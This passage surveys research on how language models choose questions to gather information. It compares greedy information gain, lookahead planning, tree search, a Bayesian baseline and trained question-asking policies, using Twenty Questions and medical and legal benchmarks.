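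Twenty Questions also leaves little room for planning to help, in theory. If a nearly even split is always available, greedy information gain is close to optimal, and seven even splits are enough for 111 items. The failures probably come more from the questions and answers themselves. GPT-4 also answered the questions, and a human check found 93.7% of its answers in this game accurate. If the errors were independent, seven answers in a row would all be right only 63% of the time, yet the planner treats each answer as certain.

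The exact recursion assumes that the learner will ask the best follow-up question. Hu and colleagues did better by averaging over all the simulated follow-ups. In the 111-item game, the success rate was 71.2% with averaging and 63.7% with the maximum. One possible reason is that the model generates new questions at every turn, so it might not generate the best simulated one again.

Later methods changed the search or the goal. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) keeps the same reward but uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates simulations on more promising branches. *Game of Thought* (2026) plans for the hardest item to identify, whereas Hu and colleagues assumed every item was equally likely.

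*InfoGatherer* (2026) includes a comparison that is less favourable to lookahead. One of its baselines takes probabilities from relevant documents, updates them by Bayes' rule and picks the next question by expected information. The table shows how often this baseline and Uncertainty of Thoughts succeeded:

| Model and task | Uncertainty of Thoughts | Bayesian baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, legal | 32.8% | 61.3% |
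| GPT-5-nano, medical | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, legal | 60.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, medical | 59.5% | 64.2% |

The planner did worse than the baseline in three of the four cases, although it asked fewer questions in both legal tests and in the medical test with GPT-5-nano. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the baseline had probabilities from documents, but it suggests that better probabilities can help more than a deeper search.

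Another option is to train a policy in advance, as Boutilier did, so that choosing a question takes little computation later. Deep Adaptive Design, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to pick the next query directly from the earlier queries and answers. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, similarly train a language model. Training rewards each question for the information it is expected to gain over the next K turns, so K = 1 gives the greedy objective.

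The rewards come from a fixed list of possibilities and a separate, larger language model that estimates the answers, so they do not depend on the trained model's own beliefs. The trained model gathered more information in Twenty Questions than methods that search during the game, with much less computation, and the training also helped in a medical dialogue test. Rewarding later turns can help when a good first question gains little by itself. The list and the estimated answers still determine what the model learns to ask, so errors in either can carry over into its policy.
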